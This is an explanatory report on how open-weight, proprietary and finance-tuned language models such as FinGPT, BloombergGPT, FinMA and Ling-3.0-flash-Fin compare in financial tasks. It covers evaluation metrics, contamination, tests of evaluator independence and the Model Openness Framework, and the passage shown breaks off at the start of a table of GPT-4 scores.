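# Open-source and proprietary language models in finance: what independent evaluations can and cannot establish

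## Open, proprietary and finance-tuned models, and what makes an evaluation independent

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the model, called parameters or weights. The trained model can classify, summarise and write text, and answer questions about it. Finance produces plenty of text for these models to process. Companies publish annual and quarterly reports, their managers answer analysts' questions on recorded calls, and news services and social media users comment on both throughout the day.

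The simplest task is classification, in which the model reads a headline and labels it, usually as positive, neutral or negative from an investor's point of view. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric FinGPT*, give the example of layoffs, which the public sees as bad news but investors may welcome. Harder tasks include finding a figure in a long company filing and computing a ratio from it, answering an analyst's question, and proposing trades. Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents*, sort 42 financial datasets into seven groups, which range from picking out names in a text to credit scoring, share-price forecasts and simulated trading. A model can do well in one group and badly in another, so its results on headlines don't establish how well it handles annual reports or trades.

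### Kinds of model

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 2 (2023), has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code. An open-source model also comes with its code and enough data or documentation for an outsider to study and rebuild it. A proprietary model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, stays on its owner's computers, and customers can use it only through a product or a paid interface. A finance-tuned model is a general model (the base model) that has been trained further on financial text or tasks, and it may be open or proprietary.

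Developers use the term "open source" loosely. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Model Openness Framework* that many models offered as "open source" are only open-weight, a practice that critics call "openwashing". This is partly due to honest confusion. Many developers do not realise that open-source licences, which cover software code, are poorly suited to a model's parameters, which are data. Other developers attach no licence. White and colleagues cite a count in which this was true of about 65% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

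A bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines, offline if necessary, so client data never leave its systems. The developer cannot withdraw or alter a copy that the bank already holds. With a proprietary model, the bank depends on the owner to protect client data and to keep the model available and unchanged, but it does not have to buy and run the hardware.

### BloombergGPT and the response to it

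In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced its own language model. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50 billion parameters and a training collection of about 708 billion tokens, the word fragments that such models read. About 363 billion tokens were financial and 345 billion came from general public sources. The financial part, FinPile, holds documents dated from March 2007 to July 2022. Most of it, 298 billion tokens, is web text from sites Bloomberg had selected as financially relevant. News, company filings and press releases make up most of the rest. Bloomberg's own journalism and analysis account for 5 billion tokens, less than 1% of the whole collection.

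BloombergGPT does not quite fit the definition of a finance-tuned model, because Bloomberg trained it from scratch on mixed data rather than adapting an existing model. It is proprietary in an unusually strict sense, since Bloomberg never released it. Wu and colleagues explain that Bloomberg's business is selling access to data, and an attacker with a model's weights can extract long passages of its training text. They judged that even limited access for researchers might lead to a leak, and published a log of the training run instead.

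*FinGPT* (Yang, Liu and Wang, 2023) was a direct reply to BloombergGPT. It argued that Bloomberg's closed data and high training cost called for an open alternative that others could afford to update. It estimated that training BloombergGPT took 1.3 million hours of graphics-processor (GPU) time and cost about $3 million. A later paper by Liu and colleagues, which shares two authors with the first, gave 0.65 million hours and $2.67 million. The lower number of hours is based on 512 GPUs running for 53 days. The dollar totals are close only because the earlier paper assumed $2.30 per GPU hour and the later one $4.10. Both cost figures are estimates by a rival project, not from Bloomberg's accounts.

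### How FinGPT works

FinGPT is better understood as a set of tools for collecting financial text, together with a family of small add-ons that modify other developers' models, than as the single model its name suggests.

Liu and colleagues started by connecting 34 internet sources of data: 19 of news, 8 of social media, 3 of company filings and 4 academic datasets. Their software removes web links, odd characters and stray spacing, then discards documents that are too short, too long, repetitive or duplicated. The text then needs labels for a model to learn from. Because professional labelling is expensive, Yang and colleagues proposed labelling each news item by the relative percentage change in the share price. A large enough rise makes the item "positive", a large enough fall makes it "negative" and anything between is "neutral". These labels are cheap and plentiful but noisy, because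 share prices move for many reasons other than a given news item. The project's later sentiment models learned from labelled news and tweets.

With labelled text in hand, the developers choose an existing open model and adapt it by a method that Microsoft researchers had published two years earlier. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the expense of ordinary fine-tuning, which changes every parameter and so produces a full-sized new model for each task. They guessed that the change a task requires is much simpler than the model itself. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each original matrix W₀ frozen and adds the product of two thin ones:

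W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer picks the rank r, which is a small number. Full fine-tuning would adjust d × k numbers, while LoRA adjusts only r × (d + k). A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a common size in models of about 7 billion parameters, holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, B and A hold 32,768 each, for a total of 65,536, or about 0.4% of the original.

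B starts as all zeros, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly like its base. Training changes only A and B. Afterwards the developer can add BA to W₀, and the adapted model runs as fast as the base model. A and B together form the adapter, which can't be used without the base model. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, but anyone using it still needed the 350-gigabyte original.

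Yang and colleagues report that LoRA cut the trainable parameters in FinGPT from 6.17 billion to 3.67 million, about 0.06%. Almost everything such a model can do with language, arithmetic or accounting therefore comes from its base model. The adapter can still have a large effect, since LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on the general language tasks that Hu and colleagues tried. But those tasks did not include long financial documents, and training an adapter to sort headlines does not train it to read a balance sheet.

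The price comparison that made FinGPT attractive also depends on the base model. Liu and colleagues give about $262 for one adaptation, against $2.67 million for BloombergGPT. Columbia University's *Financial Generative Pre-trained Transformers (FinGPT)*, a history of the project by the laboratory of one of its founders, traces the $262 to a single experiment of 64 GPU-hours at July 2023 prices and cautions against reading it as a general cost per update. The $262 also excludes the cost of training the base model. The AI4Finance Foundation, the non-profit that maintains FinGPT, estimates in its project notes that training the smallest Llama 2 model cost $4.23 million, more than BloombergGPT.

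### The project in 2026

FinGPT remains available, but its models have aged. In May 2026, AI4Finance Foundation's *FinGPT* page on Hugging Face listed 11 models, all LoRA adapters. Seven handle several tasks, two classify sentiment and two forecast share prices. Their base models include Llama 2, Falcon, MPT, Qwen and ChatGLM2, mostly with 6 to 7 billion parameters. The newest adapter, built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, dates from October 2024, and eight of the eleven date from October and November 2023. The Columbia laboratory had recorded itself as inactive in the project's code repository since November 2023, while it continued related research elsewhere.

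*FinGPT レビュー* (2026), an entry in a directory of AI tools, dates a newer software release, version 1.0.0, to about 3 April 2026. The release notes, AI4Finance Foundation's *FinGPT v1.0.0*, describe a toolkit for sentiment analysis, forecasting and research, and name no new model weights. The foundation's project notes list outside models that users can plug into one of its platforms in place of a local FinGPT model, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo as the default fallback. A person using FinGPT in 2026 may therefore be getting answers from a proprietary model, and a test of FinGPT means little unless the tester names the adapter and the base model.

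Other developers have continued to release finance-tuned open models. In November 2025, the French partners AGEFI and Dragon LLM released two 8-billion-parameter models for English and French, according to Dragon LLM's *Announcing the LLM Open Finance models* (2025). FinGPT's age is not evidence about these models or about open models in general.

### What is being compared with what

People who ask whether open models match proprietary ones in finance may have different comparisons in mind. FinGPT's developers compared a finance-tuned open model with GPT-4, a general proprietary model, and reported higher sentiment scores for their own model on several datasets. Such a result reflects both the quality of the base model and the benefit of the tuning. To separate the two, a tester has to put the same questions to the base model without its adapter.

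FinGPT's results don't show how a general open-weight model compares with a general proprietary one when neither is tuned for finance. A bank might correctly find that a 2023 FinGPT adapter is useless for annual reports and that a recent, much larger open-weight model is good enough.

A commercial product combines a model with web search, retrieval (a step that selects passages from long documents and passes them to the model), calculators and instructions that the customer never sees. White and colleagues note that developers disclose little about whether they filter or rewrite inputs and outputs. Testing a bare open-weight model against such a product compares a component with a finished service, and a gap between them may come from the search engine. Results reported under an open model's name may also come from a larger system. Lin and colleagues write that FinGPT reaches 85% accuracy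 on financial numerical reasoning, against 55% for Perplexity, a commercial search service. The "FinGPT" in that passage is a search agent, a system that works in several steps and fetches its own sources, so the figure cannot be credited to a FinGPT adapter or used to rank open against proprietary models.

### Accuracy, F1, exact match and the margin of error

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Suppose a test has 100 news items, 20 of them bad for the company, and a model flags 15 items as bad, 12 of them correctly. It wrongly flags 3, misses 8 and correctly leaves the other 77 unflagged. Its accuracy is (12 + 77)/100, or 89%, only 9 percentage points above the 80% that a program would score by never flagging anything.

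The F1 score is harder to inflate in this way. It combines precision, the share of flags that are correct (12/15, or 80%), with recall, the share of bad items that the model catches (12/20, or 60%). F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.69. The program that never flags anything scores zero. The same calculation for the 80 ordinary items gives 0.93. FinGPT's developers report weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes in proportion to their size. In this example, weighted F1 is 0.2 × 0.69 + 0.8 × 0.93, or 0.88. Weighting restores some of the inflation because the large, easy class dominates the average.

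Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference answer character for character, usually after minor cleanup of spaces and punctuation. It suits short labels, but on a revenue question it would mark "1,200 million dollars" wrong if the reference answer were "$1.2 billion". This tends to favour finance-tuned models, which have learned the expected format, over general models that reply in full sentences. A low score may therefore reflect the form of an answer rather than its content, and the only way to tell is to read the answers.

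All these scores come from a sample of questions, and another sample would give somewhat different scores. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. For accuracy p on n questions, the usual 95% interval is roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 89% on 100 questions, the margin is 6.1 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 83% to 95%. With 1,000 questions, the margin would shrink to 1.9 points.

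Suppose a rival model scores 85% on the same 100 items. In the most favourable case for the leader, it answered correctly every item the rival did, plus four more. If the two models were equally good, all four disagreements would favour the same model one time in eight. That is weak evidence for ranking them, yet leaderboards often rank models on smaller gaps. The interval also accounts only for chance in which questions were selected. Wrong reference answers, or questions that were in a model's training data, can shift a score by any amount without widening the interval.

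### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may recall an answer when the tester believes it is reasoning. The risk is high in finance because the standard test sets have been on the internet for years, along with the filings and news they were built from. It applies to both proprietary and open models. Outsiders cannot search the training data of either GPT-4 or Llama 2, since Meta released Llama 2's weights but not its data.

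A milder problem arises when a developer tunes a model on one part of a dataset and tests it on another. The FinGPT project's headline dataset, for instance, has about 82,200 training rows and 20,500 test rows. If the developer keeps the two parts separate, there is no contamination, but the tuned model has still been trained on thousands of items with the same style and labelling rules as the test rows, and a general model may not have been. A higher score for the tuned model shows that it fits that dataset well, which is useful if the user's own headlines are similar. Testing whether the skill carries over requires new material from another source.

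A related problem in tests of historical trading is look-ahead bias, the use of information that nobody had at the simulated date. For example, BloombergGPT's financial training data run to July 2022, so a test that simulates trading in 2021 would use a model trained on information about how that year turned out.

### Four tests of independence

An evaluation is independent when the people who design, run and grade it have no stake in the models being compared. In practice, some studies are more independent than others, and four questions help to establish how independent a study is.

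A developer who chooses the test questions can choose ones that suit its model, even without meaning to. Wu and colleagues argue that Bloomberg's internal tasks reflect the intended use of BloombergGPT better than public datasets do, and they are probably right. But nobody outside Bloomberg can check those tasks or learn whether other choices would have given a different result.

An evaluation's independence depends partly on who ran the models, because that person or team writes the prompts, limits the length of answers and decides how many attempts to allow. A team that has spent months learning how to prompt its own model may spend far less time on a competitor's.

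Who grades the answers matters a great deal when they are free text, and even more when the grader knows which model wrote each one. It hardly matters when the answers are checked against fixed labels, since a script does the scoring. Many studies now use an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. Readers then need to know which model was the judge, whether it or a closely related model was also being evaluated, and how often it agreed with human experts.

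An evaluation's independence also depends on who paid for it. Support can come as a grant, free use of a model or a salary. A company that sells a benchmark or a rival product has a stake too, even if it built none of the models tested.

Lin and colleagues report figures of 85% and 55% for FinGPT and Perplexity, but their paper gives no question set, sample size or grader, and its corresponding author co-wrote both of the original FinGPT papers. A reader can't confirm independence on any of the four points. The figures may still be accurate. Independence removes only one reason for doubt, since a disinterested team can still write bad questions.

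### Reproducing a result, and the Model Openness Framework

A result is most credible when someone else can reproduce it. To repeat a test, an outsider needs the questions and reference answers, the exact prompts, the model's precise version and settings, the code that ran and graded the test, and the documents and search index if the system used retrieval. The model's original answers also help, because others can regrade them without rerunning the model. To rebuild the model, the outsider would also need its training data and training code. White and colleagues complain that developers often withhold even what is needed to repeat the evaluation.

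Based on these needs, their framework groups 17 components of a model release into three cumulative classes, with Class I the most complete.

| Class | What the developer has to release |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Model architecture; final parameters; technical report or research paper; evaluation results; model card (uses, limits and risks of the model); data card (summary of the training data); sample outputs are optional |
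| II, Open Tooling | Everything in Class III, plus code for training, validation and testing; code for running the model; evaluation code; evaluation data; supporting libraries and tools |
| I, Open Science | Everything in Class II, plus a detailed research paper; the training datasets; data-preprocessing code; parameters saved at intermediate stages of training; further metadata are optional |

Outsiders can run their own tests on a Class III release, but they cannot confirm all of the developer's claims. With a Class II release, they can also rerun the developer's tests. Only a Class I release lets them check for contamination directly, by searching the training data for test questions.

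A release qualifies for the framework only if each required component carries a suitable open licence, except the training datasets, which may carry any licence. One restrictive licence on the architecture or the final parameters excludes the model from every class. White and colleagues count the Llama 2 licence as restrictive, so a working model made of Llama 2 and a FinGPT adapter would qualify for no class, however freely the FinGPT developers share their own code, data and adapters. In this report's terms, such a model is an openly documented adapter on an open-weight base. One of the FinGPT developers, Xiao-Yang Liu, is also a co-author of the framework.

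The framework excludes proprietary models by design. Anyone who tests one can publish the questions, prompts and answers for others to regrade, but rerunning the test later depends on the owner still offering the same version.

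## What developers report about their own models

### FinGPT's sentiment scores

FinGPT's best-known claim is that a small adapted model beats GPT-4 at judging the sentiment of financial text. In its project notes, the AI4Finance Foundation reports weighted F1 scores for GPT-4 and FinGPT version 3.3, an adapter on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. On Financial PhraseBank, a set of sentences from financial news, FinGPT scores 0.882 and GPT-4 scores 0.833. On FiQA-SA, which consists of headlines and microblog posts, FinGPT scores 0.874 and GPT-4 scores 0.630. On a set of finance tweets, the scores are 0.903 and 0.808. The foundation reports that training took about 17 hours on one consumer graphics card and cost about $17.

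The table identifies the rival model only as "GPT-4", although OpenAI served more than one version under that name in 2023. It includes neither GPT-4's prompt nor the test rows. FinGPT was trained on other rows of the same datasets, so it had learned their labelling conventions, an advantage GPT-4 lacked. FinGPT's developers also fine-tuned an OpenAI model, which scored 0.878, 0.887 and 0.883, about level with FinGPT. This suggests that the advantage matters. The table is therefore better evidence that fine-tuning helps than that open models outperform proprietary ones.

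GPT-4's score also depends on who reports it. *PIXIU* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a rival open model called FinMA, reports a GPT-4 score of 0.80 on FiQA-SA, while FinGPT's developers reported 0.63. FinGPT's lead falls from 24 points to 7 if the higher score is used. The two scores could differ because of the prompt, the choice of test rows or the labels. FiQA-SA's annotators scored each text on a scale from −1 to 1, so anyone converting those scores into three classes has to decide where "neutral" begins and ends.

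| Model | Financial PhraseBank (F1) | FiQA-SA (F1) | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinGPT v3.3 | 0.88 | 0.87 | FinGPT's developers |
| Fine-tuned OpenAI model | 0.88 | 0.89 | FinGPT's developers |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.63 | FinGPT's developers |
| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.80 | FinMA's developers |
| FinMA, 7 billion parameters | 0.94 | 0.85 | FinMA's developers |
| BloombergGPT | 0.51 | 0.75 | Bloomberg |

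### BloombergGPT's public and internal tests

Wu and colleagues compared Bloomberg's model with three general models with downloadable weights, GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), OPT (66 billion) and BLOOM (176 billion), but not with GPT-4. On the public tests, their prompts included five solved examples for sentiment and headlines, twenty for picking out names, and none for ConvFinQA, a set of linked questions about earnings reports.

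BloombergGPT led on four of the five public tests, though it beat BLOOM by less than one point on Financial PhraseBank. GPT-NeoX was slightly ahead on the fifth, which tested how well models identify names in text. BloombergGPT's large leads were on tests built from Bloomberg's own data. Lin and colleagues count twelve of these internal tests, five of them on sentiment. On those five, BloombergGPT averaged about 62 points and the best rival about 36. A lead of that size is plausible because Bloomberg had trained the model on similar text. It may also reflect labelling rules that the other models had never seen.

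Even the comparison on public datasets is hard to repeat, because Bloomberg did not release its test rows. Xie and colleagues instead built test sets of the same size and with the same mix of labels. Later tables that list BloombergGPT beside an open model therefore usually compare scores on different questions.

Lin and colleagues write that BloombergGPT proved domain-specific models more effective for financial tasks. BloombergGPT outscored general models from 2022, but in the table that Xie and colleagues published a few months later, it scored lower than GPT-4, which has no special financial training. GPT-4 scored 0.78 on Financial PhraseBank against BloombergGPT's 0.51, and 0.76 on ConvFinQA against 0.43.

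### PIXIU and FinBen

Xie and colleagues released PIXIU, a package containing their model, FinMA, the 128,640 examples used to train it, and FLARE, a test suite of 15 datasets covering eight tasks. They built FinMA by further training Meta's first LLaMA model, in versions with 7 and 30 billion parameters. ChanceFocus, an asset manager, was the project's main funder and employed one of the authors.

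FinMA did very well on the kinds of data it had trained on. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.97 on news headlines about gold, compared with 0.86 for GPT-4. But GPT-4 did much better on FinQA, which asks for calculations from earnings reports. It gave the exact answer to 63% of the questions, while the larger FinMA did so for 11% and the smaller one for 6%. Xie and colleagues attribute FinMA's low scores to the base model, which had seen little mathematics in training.

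FinMA's developers also kept six datasets out of its training to see whether its skill carried over, and mostly it did not. In one of the six, the model had to judge whether a sentence from a Federal Reserve meeting favours higher or lower interest rates. The smaller FinMA scored 0.49 and GPT-4 scored 0.71. On a set of news articles in which the model had to mark people, places and organisations, FinMA scored zero because it never produced the required format, while GPT-4 scored 0.77. This weakness on unfamiliar datasets is the paper's most useful result, because a developer who reports only the datasets used for tuning would miss it.

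No model could predict share prices. The suite measures this partly with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guesses. The models scored between −0.05 and 0.08 across three datasets, and a FinMA version tuned only for this task did no better.

The comparison with GPT-4 has weak points. Xie and colleagues took GPT-4's scores on six datasets, including Financial PhraseBank, from an earlier paper. They graded FinMA's answers automatically but graded some of the untuned models' answers by hand, because those models often didn't answer in the requested format. On one summarisation dataset, every model, including GPT-4, scored 0.00 on four of the five measures. These scores reflect a problem with the prompt or the grading and can't be used to judge the models. Readers can spot such faults because the developers published the full table.

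Xie and a larger team followed with *FinBen* (2024), which covers 24 tasks across 46 datasets, according to *Open FinLLM Leaderboard* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The FinBen team tested 15 models. GPT-4 performed best at extracting information and at simulated trading, and Google's Gemini performed best at writing and forecasting. Tuning models for finance improved text classification but did little for harder tasks such as answering questions. The models in both of Xie's studies are now several generations old, but the datasets are still in use.

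### The Open FinLLM Leaderboard

Many of these datasets went into a public ranking, the Open FinLLM Leaderboard. Hugging Face's *Introducing the Open FinLLM Leaderboard* announced it in October 2024 with 40 tasks, and by January 2025 it had 42 datasets. Its seven categories vary widely in size. The launch list has ten datasets for textual analysis, nine for risk management, four for answering questions about financial material and one for simulated trading. It also includes a group of Spanish-language tests.

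The people who run the leaderboard have a stake in some of the models it could rank. Lin, Zhao and colleagues include Xiao-Yang Liu and Christina Dan Wang, who co-wrote the first FinGPT paper, and Qianqian Xie and Jimin Huang, who co-wrote PIXIU. The Linux Foundation and Hugging Face are partners in the project. There is no sign that the developers skewed the ranking towards their own work. In the early table that Lin, Zhao and colleagues published, GPT-4 Turbo came first with an average of 39.2, ahead of Llama 3.1 70B with 36.2. None of the eleven models shown was a FinGPT model, so the table doesn't test FinGPT's claims.

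The numbers in that table should be read with caution. Six of the eleven models, all of them open-weight, score exactly 0 in risk management, where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model matches GPT-4 Turbo at 51.7. DeepSeek V3 scores 0 in question answering, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 39.3. These zeros look like missing results or unreadable answers, but the paper does not explain them. It is also unclear how the averages were calculated. The table shows six of the seven categories, and even if Llama 3.1 70B had scored a perfect 100 in the seventh, its plain mean would be 35.6, below the 36.2 listed. The operators must have weighted the categories, skipped some zeros or counted other tests.

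The leaderboard converts every measure to a scale from 0 to 100:

converted score = (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) × 100

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, so when it is rescaled to run from 0 to 100, a model that guesses, with a coefficient of 0, gets 50 points. A model that guesses at FinQA's numerical answers gets about 0. Averages across categories therefore combine scores for which guessing gives very different results. In forecasting, all eleven models scored between 46 and 54.8, about what they would get by guessing.

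The operators of the Open FinLLM Leaderboard test every model "zero-shot", without solved examples and, they say, without prior tuning on the datasets. They can't guarantee this last condition for models that other people trained. FinMA's training data, for example, included the training portions of several of the datasets. The operators also acknowledge in their documentation that different evaluation programs give different results for the same model on the same data. Lin, Zhao and colleagues write that they use zero-knowledge proofs, which confirm a result cryptographically without revealing the data behind it, to stop cheating, but the documentation describes this as a planned feature.

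Users can also filter the ranking by Model Openness Framework class. Lin and colleagues designed the filter for banks that have to document where a model came from and on what terms they may use it. The filter hides proprietary models and does not take accuracy into account.

### The 85% claim against Perplexity

Lin and colleagues describe no experiment behind their figures of 85% for FinGPT and 55% for Perplexity. They cite *Customized FinGPT Search Agents Using Foundation Models* (Tian, Byadgi and colleagues, 2024) for the search agent, but that paper contains no test of Perplexity and no comparison of 85% with 55%.

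Tian and colleagues wrote 108 financial questions and 200 questions about particular web pages to test their agent, which can read web pages. A correct and current answer earned 1 point, a correct but outdated answer half a point, and any other answer nothing. The agent averaged between 0.86 and 0.95, depending on the question set and the model behind it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, tested without web access, averaged between 0.11 and 0.34, but they had little chance of doing better because many questions were about pages they could not open. The experiment shows that a model answers questions about current web pages much better when it can read them. The paper also reports a score of 0.85 for spelling out abbreviations in European derivatives rules, a task that involves no arithmetic.

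The project has since renamed the agent Agentic FinSearch. Columbia University's *Demo* page and Open Finance Lab's repository, *Agentic FinSearch*, both call numerical accuracy critical but give no figure for it. *An Agent Framework for Real-Time Financial Information Searching with Large Language Models* (2025) tests a system called FinSearch against Perplexity Pro, but reports different results: 76.2% against 60.3% when both used GPT-4o, and 78.3% against 56.7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another statistic in the same passage, that 43% of Google's AI summaries on finance mislead, is much easier to trace. It matches a count of 100 searches by The College Investor, reported in Search Engine Journal's *Google’s AI Fails At 43% Of Finance Queries, Study Finds*. The 85% and 55% figures have no similarly traceable source and should carry no weight until someone publishes the experiment.

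According to its manual, Agentic FinSearch runs on a proprietary model by default. The standard option, named "FinGPT", uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and "FinGPT-Light" uses an OpenAI model. Lin and colleagues recommend the agent partly because a bank can run it disconnected from outside networks, but the repository's standard installation will not start without an access key from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

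### Ling-3.0-flash-Fin and FinFIRST

Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, has announced a much more recent finance-tuned model, Ling-3.0-flash-Fin. 凤凰网's *蚂蚁百灵推出金融增强模型Ling-3.0-flash-Fin，下周开源* (2026), a news report of 28 August, gives Ant's description. The model has 124 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion at each step, so running it takes relatively little computation. Ant took its general model Ling-3.0-flash, continued the training on financial text and then trained it to use tools. It promised to release the weights the following week. Ant tested the model on several sets of agent tasks, including Finance Agent, the benchmark behind the Vals AI leaderboard, and called the results competitive.

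The most detailed results available come from *FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Ant helped to build. Most of its authors belong to Ant's Ling team, and one is from the investment bank China International Capital Corporation. More than 50 finance professionals wrote questions that require searching the web. About one in ten of these candidate questions passed six rounds of checks, leaving 123. The experts broke each answer into small criteria worth 100 points in total.

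One question is what share of American social media advertising revenue in 2025 went to Meta's business in the United States and Canada. A model earns 10 points for finding Meta's filing, 10 for finding the industry report, 30 for extracting Meta's four quarterly figures and 20 for extracting the industry total. It earns the last 30 for summing the quarters to get $85.278 billion, dividing by the industry total of $117.70 billion and reporting 72.45%. A model passes the question in full only if it meets every criterion.

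Wang and colleagues ran 15 models, each once, with the same search, page-reading and Python tools.

| Model | Questions passed in full (%) | Share of all points (%) | Finding proper sources (%) | Computation and final answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 71.54 | 85.92 | 88.68 | 81.58 |
| Claude-Opus-5 | 69.11 | 87.61 | 89.59 | 82.72 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60.98 | 80.61 | 78.56 | 75.77 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55.28 | 77.28 | 76.83 | 66.92 |
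| Ling-3.0-flash-Fin | 52.85 | 75.07 | 82.45 | 61.25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.78 | 71.37 | 71.65 | 55.69 |

Ant's finance-tuned model came ninth of the 15 models on questions passed in full. It was better than every other open-weight model at finding official sources, and only 7 of its 70 correct answers lacked evidence, but it was weak at turning the evidence into a correct final answer. GLM-5.3, the best general open-weight model, passed ten more questions than Ant's model.

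GPT-5.6-Sol passed 88 questions and Ling-3.0-flash-Fin passed 65. Even if the two models' results differed on as many questions as those totals allow, a gap of 23 would arise by chance less than one time in fifty. The true gap may be larger, because six of GPT-5.6-Sol's outputs were missing and counted as failures. Ling-3.0-flash-Fin and the general model Qwen3.8-27B differed by only three questions, which is weak evidence that either is better, especially since each model was run once at a setting that makes answers vary.

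The developer wrote the test, ran the models and chose the grader, so three of the four grounds for independence are absent. The grader was GLM-5.1, an LLM judge from the company that makes three of the tested models. Eight finance experts checked its grading on 50 answers and found strong agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The judge read only each model's final response. Still, any bias from the developer's role would be expected to favour Ant's model, and the paper places that model well behind the leading proprietary ones. That result is more credible than the paper's praise for the model's sources.

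The FinFIRST results cover 15 models but not Ling-3.0-flash, the base model, so they don't show whether the financial training helped, or by how much.

### Two scores on one index

Ant's announcement also cited the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers. 凤凰网 reports that the score rose from 38 for the base model to 41 for the finance-tuned one. On 16 September, Artificial Analysis published scores of 23 on that index and 24 on its Finance and Accounting Index, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ant Group's Free Finance AI Model Lands on the Efficiency Frontier* (2026).

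The evidence doesn't show that Ant inflated its score by 18 points. Ant's figure is for version 4.1.1 of the index. The post as reproduced gives no version for the 23, and neither source states the settings, such as how long the model could reason before answering. If Artificial Analysis had moved to a harder version, both numbers could be right. They could also differ because Ant ran the tests itself, or because one of the figures is wrong. The 18-point difference can't be interpreted until someone scores the model on a known version with known settings.

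The rise from 38 to 41 is easier to interpret because Ant reported both scores on the same version. If those scores are right, financial training did not damage the model's general ability. Comparing the 24 on the finance index with the 23 can't show that the model is especially good at finance, because the two indices use different tests.

24/7 Wall St. goes further than the post and argues that the model undercuts the business case for paid financial models. The post makes a claim about efficiency, placing the model on a frontier of intelligence against active parameters, which means that no listed model did better with so few active parameters. To judge the business case, a bank would also need the paid models' scores on the finance index, which the article does not report.

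### What publishing code and weights adds

A developer's report can establish that a method works at all, since one success is enough to prove it. If FinGPT's table is accurate, one consumer graphics card is enough to train a good classifier of financial headlines. The report can also establish a score under stated conditions, as FinFIRST does with its fixed tools and published criteria. It can't show that the score would hold on questions someone else chose, or that a rival's model was tested as carefully. The two very different scores for GPT-4 on FiQA-SA suggest how much careful testing of a rival's model matters.

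The developers propose letting others inspect their work. Yang and colleagues argue that open code builds trust because users can inspect what they depend on, and that it saves researchers from starting over. Lin and colleagues want a bank's risk team to be able to reproduce a model's financial reasoning and search the model's training data for confidential information that could move share prices.

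The argument is good where the release is complete enough. Anyone can run FinMA on FLARE, check the reported 0.94 on Financial PhraseBank, and then try the model on this week's news. Anyone can also give FinFIRST's questions to another model or replace its judge. Nobody outside Bloomberg can run these checks on BloombergGPT. But contamination makes a public benchmark less trustworthy as it ages. Somebody also has to use a release for it to be of any value, and people who did not build the model are the most likely to find a mistake.

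## Outside tests on sentiment, headlines and short questions

In July 2025, Djagba and Odinakachukwu published *Assessing the Capabilities and Limitations of FinGPT Model in Financial NLP Applications*, which tested FinGPT's adapters on six kinds of task and compared the scores with figures for GPT-4. The two researchers, at Michigan State University and the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Senegal, were from outside the FinGPT project.

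The evaluation used three adapters, all built on Llama 2. FinGPT version 3.3, on the 13-billion-parameter model, classified sentiment. A multi-task adapter on the 7-billion-parameter model handled headlines, names and calculations. FinGPT-Forecaster, also on a 7-billion-parameter model, predicted share prices.

FinQA has 8,281 questions that eleven finance professionals wrote about the earnings reports of large American companies. To answer one, a model has to find figures in a passage and a table and do a short calculation. ConvFinQA links such questions into conversations, so a question may refer to the previous answer. In the entity task, a model has to identify the people, organisations and places in sentences from loan agreements.

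| Task and dataset | FinGPT (%) | GPT-4 (%) | Was the adapter trained on this dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of news sentences (Financial PhraseBank) | 87.6 | 86 | Yes |
| Sentiment of headlines and posts (FiQA-SA) | 95.7 | 88 | Yes |
| Yes/no questions about gold headlines | 95.5 | 86 | Yes |
| Entity recognition (FIN) | 69.8 | 83 | Yes |
| Linked calculation questions (ConvFinQA) | 28.5 | 76 | No |
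| Single calculation questions (FinQA) | 3.8 | 69 | No |
| Next-day share-price direction (three datasets) | 47 to 53 | 52 to 57 | No |
| Summaries of earnings calls (ECTSum) | No score | 30 | No |

Djagba and Odinakachukwu conclude that FinGPT is strong at classification, often about level with GPT-4, and weak at reasoning and writing, but they ran only one of the two models themselves.

### Where the GPT-4 figures come from

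The re-test gives no prompt, model version or date for GPT-4 and describes no run of it. Most of its GPT-4 figures match those in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a study from Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan's AI research group. The others match those in *A Survey of Large Language Models in Finance (FinLLMs)* (Lee, Stevens and colleagues, 2024), which collects results from other papers. The survey reports an average of 54% for GPT-4 on share-price direction, the same as the average of the re-test's three figures. That number probably came from the developers of FinMA. The summary score comes from the developers of InvestLM, another finance-tuned model.

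Li and colleagues used the models as they stood at the end of April 2023 for the first version of their study and as they stood in July for the second. Some of GPT-4's scores changed a great deal between the two versions.

| GPT-4's score (%) | First version | Revised version | Figure in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
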